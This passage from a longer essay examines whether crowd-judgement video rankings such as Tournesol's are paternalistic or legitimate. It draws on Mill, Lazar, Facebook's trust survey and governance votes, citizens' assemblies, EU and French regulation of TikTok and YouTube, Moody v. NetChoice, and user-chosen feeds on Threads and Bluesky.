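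Some of these effects reach people who never use the service. Stray and colleagues give the example of a recommender that sends crowds to a previously little-known place. The visitors may all be delighted, but their clicks don't measure what the residents think.

Users can also harm one another without any of them wanting the result. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* argues that ranking by short-term engagement tends to reproduce collective-action failures, in which everyone acts in their own interest and ends up worse off. Suppose a site has 1,000 users. Clicking on an outrageous post gives the person who clicks 1 unit of amusement, but it spreads the post and gives every other user 0.01 units of irritation. Each user gains by clicking, whatever the others do. If they all click once, each gains 1 unit and loses 9.99.

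These users could all sincerely support a ranking that demotes outrageous posts and still click on every one they see. Mill described a similar case among nineteenth-century factory workers. They might all be better off with a nine-hour day, but anyone who cut their hours alone would lose out, so they might need a law to get what they all wanted. Both the law and the ranking protect people from the combined effect of what everyone else does, without treating them as poor judges of their own good.

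The defence fails, though, when a platform demotes a video to protect viewers who would knowingly choose to watch it. The platform is then acting for those viewers' own good, even though it interferes with the person who made the video. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this impure paternalism and compares it to banning the manufacture of cigarettes to protect smokers. To avoid the charge, a platform must be protecting people who have not accepted the risk.

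Tournesol's data cannot easily show when this is so. None of its nine optional criteria asks specifically about harm to people who do not watch a video, and the default question does not record a rater's reasons. Raters who gave a video a low score may have thought it harmful to other people, a waste of the viewer's evening, or dull. A platform that wanted to rely on this defence could ask raters separately whether a video is likely to harm people who do not watch it.

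Benefiting the public also goes much further than preventing harm. The harpsichord lesson hurts nobody, so Mill's harm principle gives no reason to interfere with anyone who wants to see it. A platform that ranks the lesson lower to make room for something more useful needs a different justification, more like the one for a tax, and that includes a decision by somebody entitled to make it.

The defence fails completely when only the viewer is at risk. Suppose a recommender can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos harm such people. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart that person's stated wish to see the videos. Doing so could meet all of Dworkin's conditions, and many people would still think it right. They might appeal to soft paternalism, the view that others may step in to find out whether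 a person is acting voluntarily and with full knowledge, but must then respect the person's choice. In Mill's example, a passer-by may stop a stranger from walking onto a broken bridge if there is no other way to warn him.

Crowd judgements are a poor tool for protecting the few viewers whom a video might harm. A dieting video may be harmless or useful to most people, and raters do not know who is watching. A single score could protect those few only by hiding the video from everyone.

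### No ranking is neutral

Defenders of crowd rankings also point out that every ranking steers people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that choosing a recommender implicitly means choosing to induce particular internal states in its users. A system trained to perform well over a long period has an incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Thaler and Sunstein make a similar point about cafeterias, which have to arrange their food somehow, and any arrangement influences what people choose.

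This is a good answer to critics who talk as if viewers chose freely until a crowd interfered. Donohue likewise denies that any particular arrangement of a feed is the moral default, so that every change to it needs special justification. If YouTube replaced its present ranking with Tournesol's, it would replace one form of influence with another.

Some ranking is unavoidable, but that does not justify any particular one. A cafeteria manager who must put something at eye level still has to justify putting cigarettes there. Rankings also differ in how much control they give the viewer. An engagement ranking adjusts, if only crudely, when she stops clicking on something. A shared score changes in response to her only if she becomes a rater, and then hers is one rating among many. A list of recent videos from channels she has chosen is not neutral either, but it gives her more say than a shared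 score does.

The point also does not show that engagement ranking is paternalistic. A company that orders a feed to sell advertisements is acting for its own good, so Dworkin's definition does not apply. The Mozilla Foundation's description of YouTube is therefore accurate only to the extent that YouTube ranks videos for its viewers' sake. This hardly defends engagement ranking, since slot machines are not paternalistic by that definition either. Suppose two companies show a viewer the same home page, one out of concern for her and the other for profit. Only the first could be paternalistic, but she would have equally good reason to want a way to switch off either.

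## Who authorised the ranking?

A switch would let this viewer restore her own home page, but it would not help the people whose videos had moved down on everyone else's. Suppose a town is about to hold a referendum on a tram line, and each side has made a video. YouTube ranks videos by crowd scores, and the raters prefer the pro-tram video, so it appears at the top of home pages in the town and the opponents' video appears eighth. In the Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues, a drop of that size cut the odds that people would choose a post by about 40%. If 20% of 50,000 viewers would have chosen the opponents' video at the top, a similar effect would mean that about 13% choose it in eighth place, reducing its audience from 10,000 to about 6,500.

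The opponents cannot call this paternalism, because nobody is interfering with their choices for their own good. The viewers may be happy with what they see, and the raters may have thought only of the town's interests. The opponents have still lost 3,500 viewers through a decision they had no part in. Some of them may never use YouTube, but they will have to live with the referendum's result.

Their complaint is about legitimacy, the right to exercise power over people, as distinct from exercising it well. The philosopher David Estlund asks experts who think their knowledge entitles them to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The raters may be right that the tram video is better, but that doesn't entitle them to decide which side the town hears first.

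### Power over attention

The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) gives a general account of this kind of power. People increasingly deal with one another through social networks, search engines, online shops and other systems that he calls algorithmic intermediaries. Unlike a telephone line, which passes on whatever the callers say, a recommender system monitors how people interact and changes what reaches them. In the ADM+S Centre's notice for one of his talks, *Seth Lazar* (2023), he says such systems "shape what is possible and impossible, encouraged and frustrated". Lazar counts this as governing, although it works without coercive laws.

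He does not want to abolish this power, but he regards it as suspect until someone can justify it. It must serve good ends, follow legitimate procedures and be held by people with the authority to use it. Someone who impersonated a mayor, issued sensible parking rules and applied them fairly might do well on ends and procedures, but would have no authority.

In *Lecture II*, Lazar (2024) applies these tests to public debate. Posting takes almost no effort, so attention is the scarce resource. He admits that it is hard to say when a platform "amplifies" a post, because there is no natural baseline. Even a noticeboard outside a village shop amplifies the notices on it. He therefore measures amplification by how many people's shortlists include the post and how high it ranks on them. The scale runs from 0, for a post on nobody's list, to 1, for a post at the top of everybody's. X fills 35 places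 in a feed from a few thousand candidate posts, so moving one speaker up means moving others down.

Freedom of speech doesn't settle whose posts should rank higher. The tram opponents were free to publish their video, and nobody removed it. Lazar objects that existing theories typically assume a healthy public debate will emerge on its own once the law sets the right limits on expression. They offer little guidance to someone who must deliberately distribute attention. The law review article *Amplified Speech* describes the history of free speech as largely a struggle over the means of amplification, from printing presses and megaphones to algorithms that draw attention to some users' posts.

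Lazar thinks today's platforms fail on all three counts. They use their power mostly to make money for their owners. The people who exercise it are capricious proprietors, badly treated moderators or, at best, advisory boards without democratic authority. They act in private, with little consistency or accountability for mistakes. A ranking by crowd judgement could have better ends if the raters choose well, and better procedures if its rules are public and apply to everyone, but it is much less clear that it would have more authority.

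One reply is that newspaper editors also decide what people see, and no reader voted for them. But a campaigner rejected by one newspaper can try another, and readers usually know which way a paper leans. She has no equivalent alternative if one site has most of the audience for online video. The Persuasion commentary *Attention Is Power* criticises dominant platforms for concentrating power in "a few opaque algorithms".

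A ranking therefore seems to need more authority as it reaches more people. Tournesol's browser extension needs little if any mandate, because people choose to install it. The same scores would need a much stronger one if YouTube applied them to everybody, as Hoang hopes the large companies will. YouTube's present ranking has no mandate either, so the objection is not a reason to keep it.

### Does crowd rating supply the missing approval?

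Anyone can open a Tournesol account, so a critic of its ratings can add her own, which is an advantage over YouTube's own evaluators. Defenders can therefore say that a company which ranks by crowd judgement has handed the decision to the public, and that people who stay away are like citizens who don't vote. But citizens who don't vote usually know that an election is taking place, and their votes would have counted as much as anyone else's. Most YouTube viewers have probably never heard of Tournesol, and it gives newcomers with Gmail addresses very little voting weight on popular videos.

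The main problem is that Tournesol's raters are volunteers whom viewers didn't elect and can't remove, rather than that there are so few of them. Tournesol had just over 10,000 users in 2024 and YouTube has more than two billion, so each Tournesol user would represent about 200,000 viewers. A member of the US House of Representatives represents more than 700,000 people, but they elected her and can vote her out.

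Approving or rejecting a video is also different from approving the rules that combine one rater's judgements with other people's. When the nurse moves her slider, she expresses no opinion on the 20% quantile or the threshold of 20. In the earlier example, 75 raters liked an accurate video about a vaccine, but 25 objectors kept it from being recommended. Some of the 75 might accept that rule and others might think it outrageous, but their ratings would be the same. The WeBuildAI project came closer to asking participants to approve the rules, because they also helped decide how much weight each group should have.

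Raters may approve of every video on a home page and still object to the page as a whole. Suppose 100 raters agree that each of 20 videos about health deserves to be widely recommended, and these are the 20 highest-scoring videos on the site. A home page that follows the scores will show nothing else. All 100 raters might find this absurd, but they judged the videos two at a time and nobody asked them about the page.

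Jurors, like Tournesol's raters, decide particular cases under rules they didn't write. People accept jurors' verdicts partly because a lottery picks the jurors, and partly because elected legislators or established courts made the rules. But Tournesol's raters select themselves, and its developers wrote the rules.

Tournesol also answers that it aims to empower "intermediate bodies". In French political thought, these are the associations, trade unions, professional organisations and other groups that stand between individuals and the state. *Attention Is Power* argues that platforms have bypassed the network of mediating institutions that used to build social trust, and Tournesol's aim responds to that loss.

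Raters on a website are not yet such a body. A doctors' association has members, elected officers and a reputation to lose, and others can hold it to its public statements. Tournesol trusts the email domains of some organisations, but a World Health Organization employee who rates videos there does not speak for the organisation. A real intermediate body might publish recommendations under its own name. It would then have authority to speak for its members, though not for everyone who uses YouTube.

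### Facebook asks whom people trust

Facebook was unusually frank about why it wanted a crowd to decide. In January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would survey users about which news sources they trusted and use the answers in ranking. He wrote that Facebook could have decided for itself, but this was "not something we're comfortable with". The company had also considered asking outside experts, but thought this would probably not solve the problem of objectivity. He concluded that asking the community would be the most objective method.

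The survey asked people whether they recognised a news site and how much they trusted it, with five answers from "entirely" to "not at all". Facebook wanted to favour sources trusted across society over those trusted only by their own readers. The change would shift the mix of news in people's feeds but not the total amount, although Facebook expected a separate change to reduce news from about 5% of the feed to 4%.

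Critics said that Facebook was avoiding responsibility for its own product, that trust is a poor guide to accuracy, and that partisans would mark down outlets they disliked. Pennycook and Rand later partly answered the criticism about accuracy with experiments, at least for politically balanced ratings of sites that people already know. The criticism about partisans is weaker than it would be for an open website, because Facebook chose whom to survey and partisans could not volunteer.

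Facebook said it surveyed a representative sample of its American users. That answers one of the complaints about Tournesol, but it doesn't mean the users authorised the ranking. They said how much they trusted a newspaper, which is different from agreeing that their answers should move it up or down in a stranger's feed. The survey made Facebook's decision better informed and perhaps easier to defend, but Facebook still chose the questions, the formula and the weight of the result. It did not publish each outlet's score, so a publisher whose traffic fell could not check whether the survey was the cause.

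### Consent and the freedom to leave

If the raters cannot authorise the ranking, the viewers do not appear to have done so either. Everyone with an account on a large platform has accepted its terms of use, which typically allow the company to select and order content. But this is meaningful consent only if people know roughly what they are agreeing to and can refuse without giving up too much, and no large platform appears to meet this standard for its ranking. X changed several of its ranking weights between August and December 2026 without asking its users to agree again.

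The terms also cannot bind people who never agreed to them, and the ranking affects some of those people, such as the tram opponents who don't use YouTube.

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its terms and promised to treat the result as binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, 668,872 people voted on proposals that included ending these votes, and 88% were against. But Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required roughly 300 million voters, more than twice as many as voted in that year's American presidential election. Because fewer than one user in a thousand had taken part, Facebook treated the result as advisory and ended the votes.

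Another argument is that people who dislike a ranking can leave, so those who stay have accepted it. David Hume answered a similar argument about governments in 1748. He said we might as well claim that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep freely accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Leaving YouTube is much less drastic, but the freedom to leave is still better evidence of consent when people have somewhere comparable to go.

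For speakers, this means being able to take their audience with them. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, partly allows this by letting people move to another server and keep their followers. YouTube gives creators no equivalent way to take their subscribers to a rival. Even a perfect exit would only partly answer the objection. If a tram opponent deletes her account, the ranking still influences the neighbours who will vote in the referendum.

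### Publishing the rules and hearing appeals

Transparency requires a platform to publish its objective, its rules and enough data for outsiders to check the results. Tournesol and Community Notes come close, since both publish their code and most of the relevant ratings. X also publishes weights for its main feed. These disclosures let critics find mistakes and catch a company that doesn't do what it says. But telling people about a decision does not give them a part in making it. Readers of X's code could see the penalty for "not interested" grow in four steps, but they had no say in any of them.

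An appeal lets people challenge decisions that affect them. It requires an independent reviewer who can change the result, and reasons that people can dispute. Meta's Oversight Board partly meets these requirements. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. People can appeal Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, but not the post's ordinary place in the feed. Lazar's point about authority applies here too. Independent judges can make a power fairer, but people accept a court's rulings partly because the court belongs to a political system in which they have a say.

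Crowd rankings make appeals harder, because there may be no stated reasons to dispute. Suppose the maker of the harpsichord lesson asks why it scored 15. Tournesol could show her the formula and the public comparisons, but not why each rater moved the slider. She could point out fake accounts or a software error. But if real people thought other videos were more useful, it is unclear what an appeal panel should do. Overruling the raters would replace their judgement with the panel's, but if the panel refused to do that, her appeal could correct only technical mistakes.

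X has a partial solution for Community Notes. People can ask for additional review of a note attached to their post, which brings in more raters. This makes sense when too few people have rated the note, but less sense when the complaint is about the rules themselves.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

The failure of Facebook's votes suggests asking fewer people and giving them more time. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, proposed in 2021 that platforms refer difficult policy questions to citizens' assemblies. Organisers choose the members of such an assembly by lot, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population. They pay the members, let them question experts with different views and ask them for recommendations.

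Random selection avoids the problem of turnout. A poll of 1,000 people chosen entirely at random will usually come within about three percentage points of the whole population's answer, even if that population is a billion. The result of the Facebook vote could be much further off, because the 668,872 people who voted may have cared much more about the issue than everybody else. An assembly is less precise when people decline the invitation, but its organisers can at least see who is missing and invite others.

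Meta has tried a version of this. In December 2022 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. It later held similar forums on AI. These forums show that a company can organise such discussions in many languages, but Meta chose the subjects and the conclusions were only advisory. No large platform appears to have given a randomly chosen assembly binding power over its ranking.

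An assembly would suit a crowd ranking because it could decide the questions that raters never see. It could choose between the median and the 20% quantile, set the weight of crowd scores relative to engagement, and decide whether experts' ratings count for more. It could also look at sample home pages and reject a system that fills them with health videos. Volunteers would still rate the videos, but under rules they hadn't set, which is closer to the position of a jury.

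The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such assemblies the final say, because most citizens would have to defer to a small group whom they had not elected and whose reasoning they had not followed. The members of a random sample may think like the public at first, but their views may change after a week with the experts. The objection seems strong against an assembly that makes law, but weaker against one that replaces a decision by a company's product team, because people already have to defer to that team and have even less reason to expect it to share their views.

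Deciding who should take part is harder. A global platform could draw members from its users, but that would leave out other people its ranking affects. It could hold a separate assembly in each country, but governments might influence the selection. Somebody would also have to give the assembly its power. A company that did so voluntarily could take that power back, as Facebook did with its votes, though a law could prevent this.

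### What the European Union claims

An elected legislature can authorise a regulator to supervise platforms, including on behalf of people who don't use them. This requires a law that states what the regulator may demand, officials who answer to elected representatives, and courts that can stop them from going too far. The danger is that the government could gain influence over what citizens see, including about the government itself.

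The European Union's Digital Services Act is the clearest example. The European Parliament approved it in 2022 by 539 votes to 54, and the member states' governments also agreed. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess how the design of their recommender systems contributes to serious risks, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties.

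On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed, "For You", breached the act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when this means an endless series of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" and thinks it can harm mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. It found fault with how TikTok assessed the risk and how it tried to reduce it.

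Bada (2026) reports in *L'Europe s'attaque à l'algorithme de TikTok* that the Commission's central complaint is TikTok's reliance on how long people watch each video. The Commission thinks the "not interested" button counts for almost nothing by comparison. It wants TikTok to stop basing recommendations on watch time, give real weight to users' stated preferences, and make the controls easy to find. The act already obliges TikTok to offer a feed without personalisation, which shows videos popular in the user's region, but users have to look for it in the settings.

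TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *L'UE presse TikTok de modifier un flux « Pour toi »* (2026) also reports, and accuses the Commission of misrepresenting how its system is built. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, and no deadline has been published. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. This is the third such dispute this year, after preliminary findings on addictive design in February and on the protection of minors in July. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the recommender system among the addictive features, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications.

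TikTok's own risk report gives the Commission some support. In it, as Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company accepts that repeatedly watching similar videos may harm well-being, even if each video follows the rules. TikTok uses "dispersion" software to break up such series. It rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many rule-breaking videos on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges it has removed. Isola points out that those figures don't cover the series that dispersion is meant to break up, which consist of videos TikTok allows. The report also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

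Crowd raters might reasonably give high scores to each of 20 thoughtful videos about grief, but a recently bereaved teenager might still be worse off after watching them all in one night. A platform that replaced watch time with crowd scores would still have to show that it had considered this risk.

The Commission claims the power to set limits on rankings, but has not claimed the power to decide which videos deserve attention. It has a better democratic basis for setting limits than a platform or its raters do. Its demands would move TikTok towards what each viewer asks for, whereas Tournesol's scores reflect what other people think she should see. A platform that adopted Tournesol's scores therefore could not cite the TikTok finding as authorisation.

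The act also requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post because it is illegal or breaks their rules, and to let its author appeal. Demotion for a low crowd score probably falls outside these provisions, because a dull video is neither illegal nor against the rules.

### France's rules for YouTube creators

France is trying to regulate political balance on YouTube more directly. On 19 November 2026 Arcom, its regulator for broadcasting and online media, announced that some creators would have to follow rules on political pluralism before the 2027 presidential election. IREDIC's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), an explainer from a French institute of media law, describes two stages. From 16 March to 4 April, these creators must treat candidates equitably, which allows more time for those with more support or more active campaigns. From 5 to 30 April, candidates and their supporters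 must get equal time.

Arcom, the regulator, says it will act case by case, against obvious and repeated failures that could affect democratic debate. Unlike broadcasters, creators will not have to report speaking times routinely, and they may interview one candidate without immediately inviting the others. Arcom's president, Martin Ajdari, promised that the rules would cover only "a tiny minority" of creators, according to RTL's *Une très infime minorité* (2026). After further criticism, he wrote on 2 December that the plan was the opposite of censorship, according to Svoboda's *Arcom / Pluralisme* (2026).

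Critics question the plan's authority as well as its content. Bourreau-Guggenheim (2026), in *Et maintenant, le pluralisme imposé aux créateurs sur YouTube*, objects that no law approved the extension to creators. According to IREDIC, however, the plan rests on a law that voters approved by referendum in 1962 and another that Parliament passed in 1986, and the election rules also cover on-demand audiovisual services. Arcom argues that some YouTube channels belong in that category. The principle of balance therefore has a democratic basis, but the regulator itself decided to apply it to YouTube creators.

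Bourreau-Guggenheim also argues that the reason for the rules has disappeared. Television channels owe the public political balance in return for using scarce frequencies, whereas anyone can start a YouTube channel and contradict the existing ones. This is a good argument if the number of channels is what matters, but Lazar's account suggests that attention is now the scarce resource. A new channel can publish a reply immediately but cannot put it on anyone's home page.

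If so, the French rules regulate the wrong actor. Suppose a creator interviews ten candidates for an hour each and treats them all alike, but YouTube's recommender then shows one interview to two million people and another to 100,000. The candidates get unequal attention even though the creator gave them equal time. *Présidentielle 2027* (Bador-Fritche, 2026) raises the related question of whether Arcom can regulate platforms that algorithms dominate.

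Applying equal time to the ranking would conflict with crowd judgement, because crowd scores are meant to give better videos more attention, while the rule for the official campaign gives candidates the same amount however good they are. A platform could reconcile the two by leaving interviews with candidates out of the crowd ranking during the campaign. This would be sensible anyway, because partisans have their strongest reason to rate dishonestly during an election.

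### Ranking as protected expression in the United States

American governments are much less able to impose such rules because the First Amendment limits their power over speech. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. Trade associations for the platforms sued, and the Supreme Court decided the cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* on 1 July 2024.

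The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without finally ruling on either law, because those courts had looked mainly at a few well-known feeds. The platforms had asked for the laws to be struck down as a whole, which requires a court to consider everything the laws cover. The law review article *First Amendment Governance* notes that the decision still gave some direction about what governments may do.

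Under Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, a platform that selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards is like a newspaper editor, and the resulting feed is the platform's expression. A state may not change that selection just because it prefers a different balance of opinions. Three justices, led by Samuel Alito, thought this part of the opinion was not binding.

The majority also left open how to treat feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to any independent standard for content. A platform that ranks purely by predicted clicks might therefore have weaker protection than one that tries to promote good videos. A platform that ranks by crowd judgements of quality seems closer to the second kind, because it has adopted a standard for content, even though other people apply it. On this reading, replacing engagement with crowd scores would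 make a company's ranking harder for a state to regulate.

Constitutional protection gives the company a right against the government, but it does not answer the tram opponents, because the people affected by the ranking may still never have approved of it. A newspaper owner has the same right to print an unfair front page. The protection also means that an American legislature probably could not order YouTube to use Tournesol's scores, or to let a citizens' assembly choose its weights, even if most voters wanted it to.

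Kagan writes in the opinion that it is "critically important to have a well-functioning sphere of expression", with information from many sources, and mentions competition law as one way governments can protect it. Competition law could make it easier for viewers and speakers to leave a platform whose ranking they reject, without giving any official a say in the order of the videos.

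## Can users choose for themselves instead?

If the problem with a crowd ranking is that strangers decide what a viewer sees, the obvious remedy is to let her choose whether to follow Tournesol's raters, a different crowd or nobody. This would largely answer the charge of paternalism, but it is less clear whether it would help the tram line's opponents.

### Adjusting the crowd's scores

Viewers on Tournesol's website can use sliders to set how much each of its ten criteria counts in ordering their own list. These sliders don't change the raters' scores, and they are separate from the slider that raters use to compare two videos.

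Suppose the stroke video scores 60 on the default question and −10 on "entertaining and relaxing". The harpsichord lesson scores 15 on both, the most its six raters can give it under the regularised 20% quantile. Suppose also that the site multiplies each score by the viewer's weight for that question and adds the results. With equal weights of 1, the stroke video leads by 50 to 30. If the nurse doubles the weight on entertainment, the lesson leads by 45 to 40.

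She still depends on the raters. Hoang and colleagues made nine of the criteria optional, so scores on those criteria are probably based on fewer ratings, and Tournesol keeps a score near zero when few people have rated. She can't use the sliders to choose which raters to trust or to replace the low quantile with a median. And if the site applies its threshold of 20 to the default score first, the lesson won't appear on her list wherever she sets the sliders.

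### Borrowing another community's taste

A viewer who dislikes one crowd's judgements can look for another crowd. On 31 October 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher at Anthropic and a founding member of OpenAI, released a substitute for YouTube's home page based on recommendations from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Karpathy writes in *HackerTube* (2026) that he had opened YouTube late on a Friday night and found "an enshittified wall of slop". The next morning he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, search Hacker News comments back to 2007. Claude found about 40,000 comments that recommended a YouTube video and used them to build a catalogue of 6,454 videos on 150 topics.

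HackerTube took about two hours to build, whereas Tournesol's founders spent a year of their spare time on their platform. It was quick because it reuses comments that people had already written. Since these are comments rather than votes, software has to work out what each one meant. At least three people must have mentioned a video, in three different months, before Claude sorts the comments into recommendations, citations, jokes and criticism, according to the Taiwanese news report *Karpathy用Claude打造HackerTube，從社群留言找影片* (林, 2026). The rule stops one excited thread from getting a video onto the site.

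An outside analysis that 林 cites found that 1,658 of the videos, about a quarter, had no stored comment labelled as a positive recommendation. The site stores at most 20 comments per video, so the praise may be in comments it didn't store. Some of these videos may also be included because people kept citing or mocking them.

Viewers choose HackerTube for themselves, as they do Tournesol's browser extension, so the charge of paternalism fails. But the method works only for communities with a large public archive, and it suits people who share the community's interests. Most of the commenters were writing for a discussion and didn't know they were ranking videos, which probably kept their comments fairly honest. If HackerTube became popular, people with something to promote would have a reason to post links on Hacker News.

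### Asking in words

The large platforms have started to let users describe what they want to see. In February 2026 Meta introduced such a feature on Threads, its text-based social network, in four English-speaking countries. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of, and her feed adjusts for three days. Other users can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds.

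Having to ask in public is a drawback for someone who wants fewer posts about dieting or divorce. Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* reports that Threads added a private version in June, in which requests last one, three or seven days. Instagram and Facebook have a related tool, "Your Algorithm", which reached Facebook in October, according to Сизов's *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (2026). On Threads, the usual ranking returns when the request runs out, and Meta decides how much weight a request gets relative to everything else in its formula.

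Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a statement, linked to the account of Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, conceding that recommendations have reduced people's agency. People used to shape their feeds by following accounts, but this stopped working well once feeds filled with accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. According to the statement, giving users more control is also good for business.

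Two small studies give a better idea of what happens when people have to spell out what they want. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of that name for Bluesky, a social network similar to X. The user types a description of the feed she wants. A language model proposes sources and a list of things to include or limit, which she can edit, and then scores each post from 0 to 10 against her list. Finally, she picks one of four mixtures of relevance, recency and popularity. The popularity measure counts a repost as three likes and a reply as two, so even a feed she described herself uses weights that somebody else chose.

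Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai in the summer of 2025. They built a feed while thinking aloud in an interview, used it in their ordinary browsing for a median of 11 days, and then gave a second interview. They made 36 feeds in total, 15 of which included instructions to filter something out. Annotators compared a sample of posts with the users' instructions and judged that 70% were relevant, 16% were irrelevant and 7% should have been excluded by the system.

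Some participants found the experience liberating. One enjoyed being able to like a post without worrying about how this would affect their feed. Others found their wishes hard to put into words, or uncomfortable to read back. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it.

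They also differed in how much work they were willing to do. Four put considerable effort into improving their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made minimal changes and were content. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either gave up on them or did better with a new one.

In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) looked more closely at which controls people use. In their first study, seven people spent about an hour building Bluesky feeds on subjects of their choice, using filters and numerical weights. They often knew what they meant but couldn't find a keyword for it. One wanted less politics, couldn't find words that captured it, and demoted particular authors instead.

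In the second study, ten people each tried three versions of the system in a session of about 75 minutes. With each version, they browsed a feed, identified what they wanted more and less of, and tried to change the feed. The simplest version had buttons on each post for seeing more or less like it. The next added keyword filters, written requests and a visible list of the user's recorded preferences. The fullest could also match posts by meaning, explain why a post had appeared and undo earlier changes.

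In the fullest version, nine of the ten still used the buttons and only four wrote a request. Four people found a simpler version more demanding because they couldn't tell what had gone wrong or how to fix it. But the number who said the controls got in the way of reading rose from one in the simplest version to five in the fullest. Five said curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one, and one of them would rather "close my tab and open Reddit".

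Six participants wanted more variety, more balance or a few unfamiliar things, and none of the versions let them ask for these directly. A crowd might help by recommending videos that a viewer doesn't know enough about to request. Both studies were short, though, and drew heavily on academics or people in technical fields, who are probably more patient with such tools than most people.

### Picking among independent feeds

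A viewer who doesn't want to design a feed can choose one that somebody else has made. On Bluesky, anyone can run a "custom feed". When a user opens one, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's operator, whose server returns a ranked list of posts (Greenwood and Garg, *Paper Skygest*, 2026). Bluesky places no constraints on the list. For example, a feed called "Quiet Posters" favours people who seldom post. Paper Skygest, which Greenwood and Garg run, shows posts about academic papers by people the user follows, newest first.

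Bluesky has roughly 40,000 custom feeds by 18,000 creators, according to *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026). If choice took the politics out of ranking, one would expect to see it there. Wang and Singhal tested whether the feeds give the same words the same chance of being read. From February to April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts on 1,366 public feeds about every ten minutes. On 250 of the feeds, they found 64,853 sets of posts with identical text by different authors, published within two hours of each other and competing for places on the same list.

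In 33% of the sets, one copy was on the list and another was missing. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten and another was missing. The author's history on the feed was the best predictor of which copy did well. When one author had been listed before and the other hadn't, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the newcomer had more followers, their copy ranked lower 74% of the time.

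Wang and Singhal measured exposure as 1 divided by a post's rank, so a post in first place scores 1 and a post in tenth place scores 0.1. Being new to a feed reduced an author's exposure by 0.061, about as much as a post in sixteenth place gets. None of the 304 other features they tested, such as whether a post had an image, explained the gaps in exposure.

There are innocent explanations for some of this. A feed for astronomers may admit only people its operator has vetted, and it should then list the astronomer's copy and leave out the stranger's. Wang and Singhal couldn't check this because most of the feeds' rules are hidden. The duplicates were also mostly headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, often from paired accounts, and an operator might reasonably want only one copy of a greeting. But the newcomers' disadvantage was nearly as large after the researchers allowed for which copy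 came first, so a rule that drops later duplicates cannot explain it.

The audit is hard to reconcile with the idea that choice removes the politics from ranking, though it doesn't establish that anyone was treated unjustly. Readers choose a feed, but its operator decides whose posts they see. If the opponents of the tram line were new to the town's most popular local feed, they might lose out to an established account that posted the same words. They would have no more say over that operator's rules than over YouTube's. They would be better off than on YouTube in one respect, because another operator could list their posts and readers could switch to that feed without leaving Bluesky.

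### Separating ranking from hosting

Bluesky's arrangement resembles a proposal called "middleware", in which a platform stores and delivers posts while independent services rank or filter them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is its best-known supporter. With Barak Richman and Ashish Goel, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the main danger of the large platforms is their concentrated power over public debate. He has compared this power to a loaded gun lying on a table. The people in the room may not intend to use it, but relying on that would be unwise.

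Under middleware, a newspaper, a charity, a doctors' association or Tournesol could offer to rank YouTube videos for anyone who wanted it. This would suit Tournesol's aim of strengthening intermediate bodies, and it would need much less of a mandate than a score that YouTube imposed on everybody. No government would have to decide which ranking was best, which makes the idea attractive in the United States, where the First Amendment limits what legislators can demand.

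The legal scholar Daphne Keller, who is sympathetic to the idea, described four difficulties in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2021. Outside services would have to process enormous amounts of material quickly. They would need a source of income. Checking content in many languages is expensive, and several competing services would each have to do it. A service that ranks a user's feed may also need to see what her friends have posted, although they never agreed to share it with the service.

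Bluesky avoids part of the privacy problem because posts there are public, but a feed's operator still learns who opens it and when. Greenwood and Garg use these records for research. They tell new users this and let them opt out, but they added the notice several months after the feed began. A less scrupulous operator could collect the same information without telling users.

Platforms that rely on advertising have little reason to cooperate, because other rankings tend to reduce use. El Malki and colleagues cite figures showing that Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day in 2021. In Meta's experiments with partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. An outside service also depends on the host's permission. Karpathy needed an access key from Google to look up details of YouTube's videos,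 and companies can stop issuing such keys. Middleware on the largest platforms would probably require a law.

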